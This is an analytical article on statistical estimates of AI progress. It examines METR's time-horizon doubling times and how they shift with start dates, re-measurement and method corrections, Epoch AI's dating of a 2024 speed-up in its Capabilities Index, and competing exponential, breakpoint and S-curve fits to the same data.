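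METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. It did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. The updated trend from 2019 therefore combines the old estimates for these three models with new estimates for later ones.

METR published doubling times for three windows, all ending with models from November 2025. The intervals in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and METR gave none for the hybrid or for the fits from 2024:

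| Window | Original tasks: doubling time (days) | Growth a year | Time Horizon 1.1: doubling time (days) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to November 2025 | 195.8 (162–223) | 3.6-fold | 196.5 (hybrid) | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to November 2025 | 165.3 (129–211) | 4.6-fold | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 to November 2025 | 108.9 | 10-fold | 88.6 | 17-fold |

Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 makes the slope 1.8 times as steep on the original tasks and 2.2 times as steep on the new ones. Re-measuring the models has a smaller effect, making the slope 26% steeper in the fit from 2023, 23% steeper in the fit from 2024 and no steeper in the fit from 2019. METR described the change in the 2023 fit as 20% faster progress, but a 20% shorter doubling time means about 25% more doublings a year.

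The new measurements changed the recent fits but had little effect on the fit from 2019, because models far from a fit's average date have more influence on its slope. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 is the first point in the fit from 2023, and its measured horizon fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. At the other end, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, from 289 minutes to 320. A line joining just these two models has a doubling time of 172 days on the old measurements and 151 on the new ones. In the fit from 2019, GPT-4 is much closer to the average date, and the three oldest models, whose scores did not change, have far more influence on the slope. The doubling time of a line from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 fell only from 189 days to 187.

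METR's new estimate of recent progress is faster largely because METR lowered GPT-4's score, which accounts for about four-fifths of the apparent speed-up in the line from GPT-4. The estimates for other recent models changed more than the one for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%.

The trend that mixes old and new measurements is probably still a fair estimate of the average doubling time since 2019. If re-measurement had also lowered GPT-2's horizon by 35%, the line from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 would have a doubling time of 179 days instead of 187. A fall that large is unlikely because all the added tasks came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people at least a minute, while GPT-2's 2-second horizon depends on much shorter tasks. METR found that the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before, as they would if re-measurement had made the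 series bend more.

The change in testing software probably explains little of the revision. METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems and got nearly the same horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR attributed most of the revision to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR cautioned that this is not very reassuring. The interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two versions share most of their tasks. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

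Many readers took the update as news about AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written in response, argued that horizons were growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. METR's fit to data from 2024 onward implies faster growth, 17-fold a year, though both estimates use Time Horizon 1.1. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable fraction of computing spending. A change of pace around 2024 would explain why later start dates give faster rates, and analysts have tried to date such a change. But a curve that steepens throughout would produce the same pattern.

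### What measurement errors can do to the rate

METR found a mistake in its method in early 2026. Until 3 March, its program penalised steep success curves when estimating a model's horizon, which made all the curves a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and gives a longer horizon. Weak models got shorter horizons, so the mistake exaggerated growth. Correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, according to METR's March 2026 note.

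A 20% cut sounds large, but it is only a third of a doubling. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a corrected horizon of 12 hours, about 7.5 doublings above GPT-4's 4 minutes. The table shows the doubling time of a line joining these two models if GPT-4's horizon stays fixed and Claude Opus 4.6's changes by the amounts in METR's note:

| Measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon (hours) | Doubling time since GPT-4 (days) |
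|---|---|---|
| Corrected method | 12.0 | 141 |
| Before the correction, if the cut was 20% | 15.0 | 136 |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours, if the cut is 15% | 10.2 | 146 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths, central estimate | 8.4 | 152 |
| Alternative success curve, largest reduction | 7.8 | 154 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 | 157 |

Changing the first model has a larger effect. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon stays at 12 hours, a line drawn to it from GPT-2 gives a doubling time of 177 days, while a line from GPT-4o, whose horizon is about 5 minutes, gives 88 days. An error in the newest model's horizon would change a fit to many models less than a line between two, but most of these corrections would lower several recent horizons at once.

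The adjustment for errors in task lengths is the least certain. METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR added more noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave a reduction of about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. A 60% reduction would give a doubling time of 172 days since GPT-4, almost as slow as the line from GPT-2.

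The shape of the success curve affects the estimated horizon because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 perfect scores on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could fall more steeply, so it reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

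METR also tried about ten other ways to estimate the horizon, including local regression over task length with a span of one half. The local regression predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as the standard curve. A simpler version of the standard curve, with the same steepness for every model, predicted these results best.

Changing the curve has less effect on the trend. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* compared METR's curve with an isotonic fit, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. For 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, the doubling time was 121 days with METR's curve and 130 with the isotonic fit. For the 80% horizon, it was 121 days with METR's curve and 111 with the isotonic fit. These results show no sign that METR's curve consistently makes progress look too fast or too slow.

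Uncertainty about human speed makes little difference to the trend either. In the November 2026 reanalysis, which changed doubling times by less than 10%, ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error in human speed as large as the typical difference between people. This error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly changed the slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line, and therefore the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If METR did, the long tasks would take a typical engineer longer than the recorded times suggest, and the estimated horizons of the newest models would be too short. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were 24 hours and GPT-4's stayed at 4 minutes, the doubling time between them would be 125 days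 instead of 141.

Switching to a different benchmark can matter as much as changing the start date. The doubling time for 2024 models was 143 days on METR's tasks, but Kwa and colleagues got only about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The task lengths in SWE-bench Verified are estimates for engineers who already know the code. Kwa and colleagues suggested that these estimates may understate the time an outside contractor would need, especially for easier tasks. That would make the earlier models' horizons too short and the estimated growth too fast.

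Part of the start-date effect may come from the unusually easy doublings that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. These make up nearly half the doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, but only 30% if the count starts at GPT-2. A fit that starts in 2023 therefore includes a larger share of easy doublings, which would make recent progress look faster even if the underlying pace had not changed.

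### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks, none of which took people more than 30 hours, were nearly too easy to measure the best models. In May, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. These unreliable measurements most affect fits with a late start, because the newest models have the most leverage in them.

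METR's next update added harder tasks, including some that would take people far longer than any in the original set and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

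A doubling time of 110 days means progress is 1.8 times as fast as in the January fit to data since 2019, 19% faster than in the fit since 2023, and 19% slower than in the fit since 2024. The January update used new tasks and mostly the same models, yet its slope since 2023 was 26% steeper than before, so the change of tasks alone could explain a 19% difference in either direction. The headline figures therefore support a faster pace than the average since 2019 but can't show whether progress sped up or slowed during 2026.

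A doubling time of 3.6 months means that horizons grow 10-fold a year, the pace that *METR Time Horizons* estimated after the January update. That post predicted a slowdown, which had not appeared in METR's headline rate by November, although the prediction also covers 2027.

The new rate applies to tasks that a program can score. Models are also improving at work that needs judgment, but that trend is harder to quantify. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported. The staff rated designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings can't be converted into hours of human work, so they don't give a doubling time from any start date. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult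 to establish.

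## Dating the 2024 speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI searched its own index for a change of pace and dated one to April 2024, when the best models' scores went from rising about 8 points a year to about 15. The later rate changes little when the data or method changes. The earlier rate is much less certain because it depends on a handful of old models, which makes the size and date of the speed-up uncertain too.

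### Fitting two joined lines

The simplest curve with a change of pace consists of two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint $\tau$:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t - \tau)$$

The last term is zero before $\tau$, so the slope is $b$ before the breakpoint and $b + c$ after it. The curve can bend at the breakpoint but can't jump. For any $\tau$, ordinary least squares finds $a$, $b$ and $c$. The analyst repeats this for many candidate dates and keeps the date with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared gaps between the points and the curve.

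A curve that may bend always fits at least as well as a straight line, so a lower RSS doesn't show that the pace changed. Analysts therefore use criteria that charge for each extra parameter. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{AIC} = n \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = n \ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k \ln n$$

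Here $n$ is the number of points and $k$ the number of parameters, and a lower value is better. The bend adds two parameters, $c$ and $\tau$. With 17 points, it has to reduce the RSS by at least 21% to lower the AIC and 28% to lower the BIC.

### The April 2024 break

Epoch AI used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The standard index starts in 2023, so Epoch AI extended it backwards and admitted older models with as few as three benchmark scores. Seventeen of the 149 models set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 breakpoints and estimated its intervals with a bootstrap over the models:

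| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Acceleration factor | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The bend reduces the RSS by 42%, enough to lower the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts these differences into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend.

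Those figures probably overstate the evidence for a bend. AIC tends to favour complicated curves when there are few points, and the usual small-sample correction, which adds $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$, cuts the evidence ratio from 13.5 to about 4. Neither criterion fully accounts for the search over thousands of dates, which gives the curve more chances to fit noise than one ordinary parameter would. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, the fit with a bend scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. A change of some kind is likely, but 17 points are too few to be sure.

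The best-fitting date for the break is only approximate, because on Epoch AI's published scores any break between the end of February and late May 2024 gives an RSS within 3% of the minimum. Even a break on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, gives an RSS only 15% above the minimum. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. With the September break, the slope is 9.1 points a year before it and 16.8 after, and the acceleration factor is still 1.85.

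Changing one model's release date can move the break by weeks. The scores behind the April result include a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 132.3 points and a date of 24 May 2024. By September 2026, Epoch AI had separate entries for two versions, one from May 2024 with 127.2 points and one from September 2024 with 132.7. With those dates, neither version sets a record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces Gemini 1.5 Pro in the series. The best break then falls on 13 May 2024, five weeks later than in the April result.

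### A bend or a jump

In a later analysis, Epoch AI split the index by model type instead of by date. The frontier of reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, while the frontier of non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Each frontier included only models that beat every earlier model of their own type, which gave 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning ones. Epoch AI treated every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

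The two analyses estimate similar recent rates, 15 and 14 points a year. Their dates for the speed-up differ by five months, mainly because joined trend lines can't jump to a new level. On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. Joined lines can reach that higher level only by climbing to it, so the steep part has to begin months before the first reasoning model.

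Curves that allow a jump fit Epoch AI's 17 records about as well as the April bend does:

| Curve | Parameters | Slope before and after (points a year) | Jump (points) | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 10.9 throughout | none | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Joined lines, break on 8 April 2024 | 4 | 8.3, then 15.5 | none | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Separate lines, split at o1-mini | 4 | 8.3, then 13.5 | 4.7 | 43.0 | 46.3 |
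| Parallel lines, split at o1-mini | 3 | 8.8 throughout | 7.1 | 44.2 | 46.7 |

The split at o1-mini adds no parameter for its date, because the date comes from a product release, not a search through the scores. The records up to December 2025 couldn't distinguish a lasting speed-up from a single 7-point jump with no change of pace afterwards, because differences of about one unit in AIC or BIC are too small to choose between curves.

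Later releases are evidence against a single jump with no change in slope. On those parallel lines, the best model in June 2026 should have scored about 156. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, close to what both curves with a steeper second line predict. The lasting speed-up looks real, but it may have come with a jump in September 2024 instead of a bend in April.

The earlier rates of 8 and 6 points a year are also less alike than they look. The 8-point rate averages three very different periods. The record rose by 14.6 points in the three months from Gopher to GPT-3.5, by 7.2 in the following year to GPT-4, and by 0.8 in the year after that. The 6-point rate leaves out the fast start but includes non-reasoning models released as late as February 2025, when progress had already picked up.

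GPT-4 has a leverage of 0.68, so it strongly affects the 6-point rate. Without it, the non-reasoning frontier rises by 10.8 points a year, and reasoning models appear to improve 1.3 times as fast instead of 2.2 times. Epoch AI chose this start date because it considers GPT-4 the first truly frontier model in the standard data set. That is a sensible reason, but the start date accounts for much of the difference in speed between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

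### How often the method finds a break that isn't there

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a similar two-line method on simulated data, where the right answer was known. A typical run had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, and each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. In some runs, capabilities suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast. The program estimated capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, fitted two joined lines to the frontier, and reported an acceleration if the second slope was more than a set multiple of the first.

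In the simulations with moderate noise, a doubling of pace was detectable within two to three months when every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Real series contain fewer models per year than the simulated ones. Epoch AI's series has 149 models over four years, or about 37 a year, compared with 60 a year in the typical simulation.

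The method also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations where the pace never changed, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. For an analyst who considers an acceleration 50% likely, an alarm would raise that probability to only 72%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

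On the real data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the paper's raw scale. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the twofold threshold, so the method didn't officially detect an acceleration. The threshold is arbitrary, though, and a ratio of 2.05 would be practically the same result. The paper's text dates the break to April 2024, but a caption gives March.

The paper also fits a formula that converts its capability scores into METR's time horizons. The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and it converts the two slopes into doubling times of about 6.4 and 3.3 months. Kwa and colleagues found a similar change on METR's tasks, from a doubling time of about seven months over the long run to under five months for 2024.

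The simulations contained either one sharp change or none. Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. A two-line fit would still give a single date, somewhere in the middle of the change. The April 2024 analysis compared the two-line fit only with a straight line and left a comparison with smooth exponential growth for later work.

### Dates for METR's series

METR's time horizons show a speed-up in 2024 as well, but analysts disagree about the month:

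| Analyst | Data | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | METR's original 50% horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | October 2024 |
| An independent analyst | 50% horizons of public record-setting models | March 2024 |
| The same analyst | 80% horizons of public record-setting models | April 2024 |
| A second independent analyst | Record-setting models from GPT-2 onward, with a random fifth of them removed in each of several thousand fits | Median late April 2024; 5th to 95th percentiles from the start of 2023 to mid-May 2024 |

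Epoch AI found that progress became 40% faster after a break in the trend in October 2024. In the time horizons it published, the doubling time falls from 6.6 months to 4.6 months.

The October date depends partly on how Epoch AI dated two older models. Its table of METR's results lists GPT-3.5 under September 2023 and GPT-4o under November 2024. Better models were already out by those dates, so neither counts as a record. But METR's original data put GPT-4o in May 2024, and Epoch AI's capability index puts GPT-3.5 in March 2022. With these earlier dates, both models count as records and the best break moves back to between May and July 2024, which closes much of the gap between October and the spring.

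The second independent analyst's range doesn't include October 2024. Removing models at random tests whether the break depends on particular models but doesn't account for errors in the remaining dates and scores, so the true uncertainty is wider than the range.

That range is also lopsided. Half of the fits put the break in the three weeks after late April 2024, while the other half are spread over more than a year before that. Epoch AI's interval for its own index also extends much further before its estimate than after it. Few models set records in 2023, so moving the break through those months has little effect on the fit. Moving it through the second half of 2024 affects the fit more, because records came every month or two.

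### The scores from before 2023

Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models released before 2023 are highly uncertain. Gopher, from December 2021, scores 104.0 on the extended index, with an interval from 82.3 to 109.5. The interval is 33 points wide for Megatron-Turing, from January 2022, but less than 7 points wide for Gemini 3 Pro, the last model in that data set to set a record.

These uncertain scores largely determine the earlier slope. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone account for three-quarters of the squared error in Epoch AI's two-line fit. Keeping the break at 8 April 2024 and changing the old scores gives these results:

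| Scores from before 2023 | Slope before | Slope after | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| All 10 points lower | 12.8 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| All 3 points higher | 7.0 | 15.6 | 2.2 |

Both changes are within the published intervals. Errors in these scores may well run in the same direction, because the old models share a few old benchmarks, and any error in linking those benchmarks to newer ones would shift all the old models' scores together.

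Epoch AI reports that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. This holds for the recent rate and, roughly, for the date of the speed-up, but not for the acceleration factor. If the series starts with GPT-4, a break on 29 February 2024 gives a later slope of 16.0 points a year, but the earlier slope falls to 1.3, so the acceleration factor rises from 1.85 to about 12.

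With that start date, the bend depends on GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 scored 125.8, about 14 points above where the line through the later records would put it. Because it is the only point before the break, the earlier line can always pass through it exactly, and a break almost a year earlier would fit just as well. The factor of 12 reflects one outstanding model followed by a year with hardly any new records, not a normal rate of progress before 2024.

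Epoch AI has since changed how it estimates uncertainty. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry described the new Bayesian version of the index on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* staff page. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the program now estimates a probability distribution for each model's capability and for each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Each benchmark also has its own noise level, $\sigma_b$. If a model's expected score is $\mu$, the standard deviation of its actual score is

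$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With a $\sigma_b$ of 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50% and 6 points when it is 90%. A surprising result on a noisy benchmark changes a model's estimated capability less than the same result on a reliable one. The published ECI is the mean of the distribution, with a 90% interval around it.

The new method should help date a break. Each draw from the distribution contains a score for every model, so an analyst can fit two lines to each draw and see how much the breakpoint varies. This would account for errors that the old models share, but it wouldn't make up for missing benchmark results. The standard index that Epoch AI used in September 2026 also left out models from before 2023.

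Epoch AI sets the scale of the index by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 20 points apart, which leaves those two scores with no uncertainty. The models came out 413 days apart, so the index rises by 17.7 points a year between them whatever the benchmarks show. Because both came out after the April break, the later slope looks precise partly as a result of how the scale is set, and much of the uncertainty in the acceleration factor ends up in the earlier slope.

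### Whether a point is always worth the same

Another objection concerns the index's vertical scale, and more careful intervals can't resolve it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no current measure of AI has units of constant size. A test can show that one model is better than another, but the distance between them depends on assumptions in the scoring formula. If points above 129 are easier to gain than points below it, the index will bend upwards when models pass 129, even if they improve at a constant pace.

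Stretching the whole index leaves the acceleration factor unchanged, but stretching only part of it does not. Let $C$ be a model's capability on the index, and let $C' = g(C)$ be the same capability on a scale that is stretched in places. The formula for the expected score becomes

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[\,g^{-1}(C') - D_b\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard S-shaped curve. This predicts exactly the same benchmark results as before, but the curve for each benchmark now has a slightly different shape. The program prefers the original scale only because it assumes that every benchmark has the standard shape, apart from its difficulty and slope. Lewis considers that assumption doubtful. Without it, the scores would establish the order of the models and little about the distances between them.

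Lewis also suggests how the same false bend could appear in two indices. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out around 2024, just as companies were building models good at such work. In the fitted index, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The slope $\alpha_b$ in the formula is meant to correct for this, but it can do so reliably only if the assumption about shape is right.

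METR's task set also changes in kind as the tasks get longer. The shortest tasks are single steps, while most of the longer ones need many steps in a row. A small improvement on each step produces a large improvement on a long sequence, so the longer tasks may separate models more sharply. Progress on METR's tasks speeds up at about the point where the short tasks end. If Lewis is right, the two indices don't corroborate each other, because both switched to reasoning-heavy tests as reasoning models arrived.

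Some evidence, however, suggests that the scale itself did not make progress look slow just below 129 points. If it had, any group of models crossing that range should have looked slow. The best models took 14 months to get from GPT-4's 125.8 points to GPT-4o's 128.3, but models with downloadable weights went from 125.5 to 129.3 in under five months, between DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and Qwen2.5-72B that September. This evidence is weak because developers of the downloadable models could copy methods that already worked, and because the scores are uncertain by several points. It also doesn't rule out an effect from the new benchmarks, which had begun to appear by then.

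*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested the related worry that companies tune their models to the benchmarks they report. It compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading companies publicize with estimates from those they don't. The publicized benchmarks gave scores only 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two to three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. But the comparison used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, so it can't show whether the switch from older benchmarks caused the speed-up in the index.

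Lewis calls the evidence for the artefact far from conclusive, and nobody has yet shown that it is large enough to produce the whole speed-up. Epoch AI could test for the artefact by scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before the model came out, or by trying other shapes for the benchmark curves. If the speed-up still appeared after both changes, the artefact would be a much less likely explanation.

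## Rival curve shapes fitted to the same METR data

Two reanalyses from February 2026 fitted different curve shapes to METR's data and reached very different forecasts. One found that steady doubling and faster-than-exponential growth fit the data equally well. The other fitted S-curves, on which progress soon levels off. Horizons measured since then are strong evidence against the S-curves but don't yet show whether growth is steady doubling or something faster. Epoch AI has made a wider comparison of curves, on four measures of progress.

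### One model instead of two stages

METR estimates the horizons first and the trend afterwards. This two-stage method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard and each horizon as a known number. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated everything together from the pass-or-fail results, with a Bayesian version of the statistics that examiners use to score tests:

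$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

$$b_i = \alpha + \kappa \log t_i + u_i, \qquad \theta_m = f(d_m) + v_m$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $b_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$, and $a_i$ is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time $t_i$ a human needs for the task, and $u_i$ is how much harder or easier the task is than that time predicts. Ability follows a trend $f$ in the release date $d_m$, and $v_m$ is how far the model is above or below that trend.

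The task term is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

The assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time is reasonable overall. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated difficulty from model results on several benchmarks and found the same relation. Despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). The flat stretch therefore distorts some individual horizons but doesn't change the overall trend much.

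### Four trajectories with the same past

Moss tried four shapes for $f$. A straight line in ability means a constant doubling time. A quadratic curve lets doubling times shrink, and a power law lets them shrink or grow. A saturating curve levels off at a maximum ability. These are the forecast dates for a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals:

| Trajectory | One month | 125 years |
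|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Even excluding the saturating curve, the central estimates of when the time horizon reaches 125 years differ by two and a half years, but the data provide little reason to prefer any of the four curves. Moss compared them by leave-one-out prediction, which sums the logarithms of the probabilities that each curve assigns to results left out of the fit. The totals differ by at most about 6 points over roughly 3,000 pairs of AI models and tasks, a difference of about 0.2% in the typical probability.

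This kind of score is probably also a weak test of the trend. If the analyst hides one model's result on one task, they can still estimate the model's ability from its other results, whatever the shape of $f$. Hiding all the newest models' results and predicting them from those of older models would test the trend more directly.

The linear trend gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), almost exactly METR's own figure for models since 2023. Moss's main fit also starts in 2023 because it uses only the models in Time Horizon 1.1. Adding the older models narrows the spread in predictive scores to about 3 points, but it also introduces a visible kink that a single smooth curve doesn't fit well.

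Moss did not fit a trend with a breakpoint because the fits take so long to run, but Korenblit later added one. The breakpoint falls in early 2024, close to Epoch AI's date, and the slope rises from 0.41 to 3.14. The best weighted mix of the two sets of predictions gives 64% of the weight to the trend with the breakpoint and 36% to the straight line. Korenblit said this leans toward the breakpoint but is not a clear win. The size of the increase is doubtful because few models come before the breakpoint.

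Moss's intervals are also too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact. This matters much less than the choice of trajectory, since errors in those times changed the doubling time very little in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

Moss's analysis also claimed that METR overstates 80% time horizons about tenfold, but this claim has held up less well. A model may have an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length but a much lower chance on a random task of that length, because the hard tasks pull the average down. Moss argued that METR reports the first kind of horizon. METR staff replied that their method is closer to the second, and Moss withdrew that part of the argument. Alexander Barry's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated task lengths as real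 differences in difficulty. The choice of definition shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. It moves the date when the 80% horizon reaches one month by 11 to 20 months, depending on the trajectory.

### An S-curve for base models and another for reasoning

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their simplest curve is a single S-curve in the horizon itself:

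$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

It rises to a ceiling of $\gamma$ and has its inflection point, where growth in hours per month starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. They also proposed a curve that treats reasoning as a separate technology, which multiplies what the base model can do:

$$h = \gamma_1\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)\,\big[\,1 + \gamma_2\, r\, \sigma(\theta_1 d + \theta_2)\,\big]$$

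Here $r$ is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 otherwise. The inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth in base abilities began to slow about two months after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and reasoning kept the total growing for a while. Further growth would need another breakthrough of similar size.

Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this idea. A product of identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection. In between, the growth rate drops each time one component flattens, so doubling times get longer, but in METR's data they get shorter. The fitted curve can reproduce this shortening because its reasoning component has its own steepness and appears only in late 2024.

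The S-curves appear to fit much better than METR's exponential:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| S-curves for base and reasoning | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Splines for base and reasoning | 512 | 23 |
| Exponentials for base and reasoning | 2,875 | 54 |

But these errors are weak evidence about which curve shape fits best. The pair of exponentials becomes a single exponential when $\gamma_2$ is near zero, so its best possible fit must be at least as good as METR's. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the pass-or-fail results instead of the horizons. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise the error in the table. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

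Measuring errors in minutes also has much the effect of a late start date. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes, so a 10% error there counts as much as overestimating GPT-4's horizon by a factor of 3.5. A hundredfold error for GPT-2 would count for less than either. The single S-curve therefore mainly fits the 2025 models, whose horizons happened to rise almost linearly in minutes. This is probably why Kwa and colleagues, who also tried an S-curve, found an inflection point far in the future.

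### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

Long before its inflection point, an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. If $E$ is the height of that exponential and $C$ is the ceiling, the S-curve's height is

$$h = \frac{E}{1 + E/C}$$

Suppose the exponential has reached 5 hours. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the S-curve is at 4.8 hours, and with a ceiling of 200 hours it is at 4.9. No one could detect such a difference in horizons that are uncertain by a factor of two. Even at the inflection point, where $E = C$, the two curves differ only by a factor of two, which is METR's usual margin of error for one model.

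Doubling an S-curve's ceiling and moving its inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the ceiling or the inflection point until growth has visibly slowed. METR gives this as its reason for not fitting an S-curve, since small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes". Ge and colleagues give precise dates without uncertainty intervals, and any fair interval would be wide.

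### The forecasts against later measurements

Ge and colleagues offered their curves as a plausible alternative to compare with future data, not as a firm forecast. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection dates imply rough ceilings. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the best measured horizon soon after June 2025 was Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes. The single S-curve would therefore level off at about three and a half hours.

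Claude Opus 4.5 passed that level in the same month as the last model in their data. METR measured its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, but the interval, from under 2 hours to over 20, was too wide to confirm that it had passed the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By then METR had changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at 5.4 hours, just above the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval.

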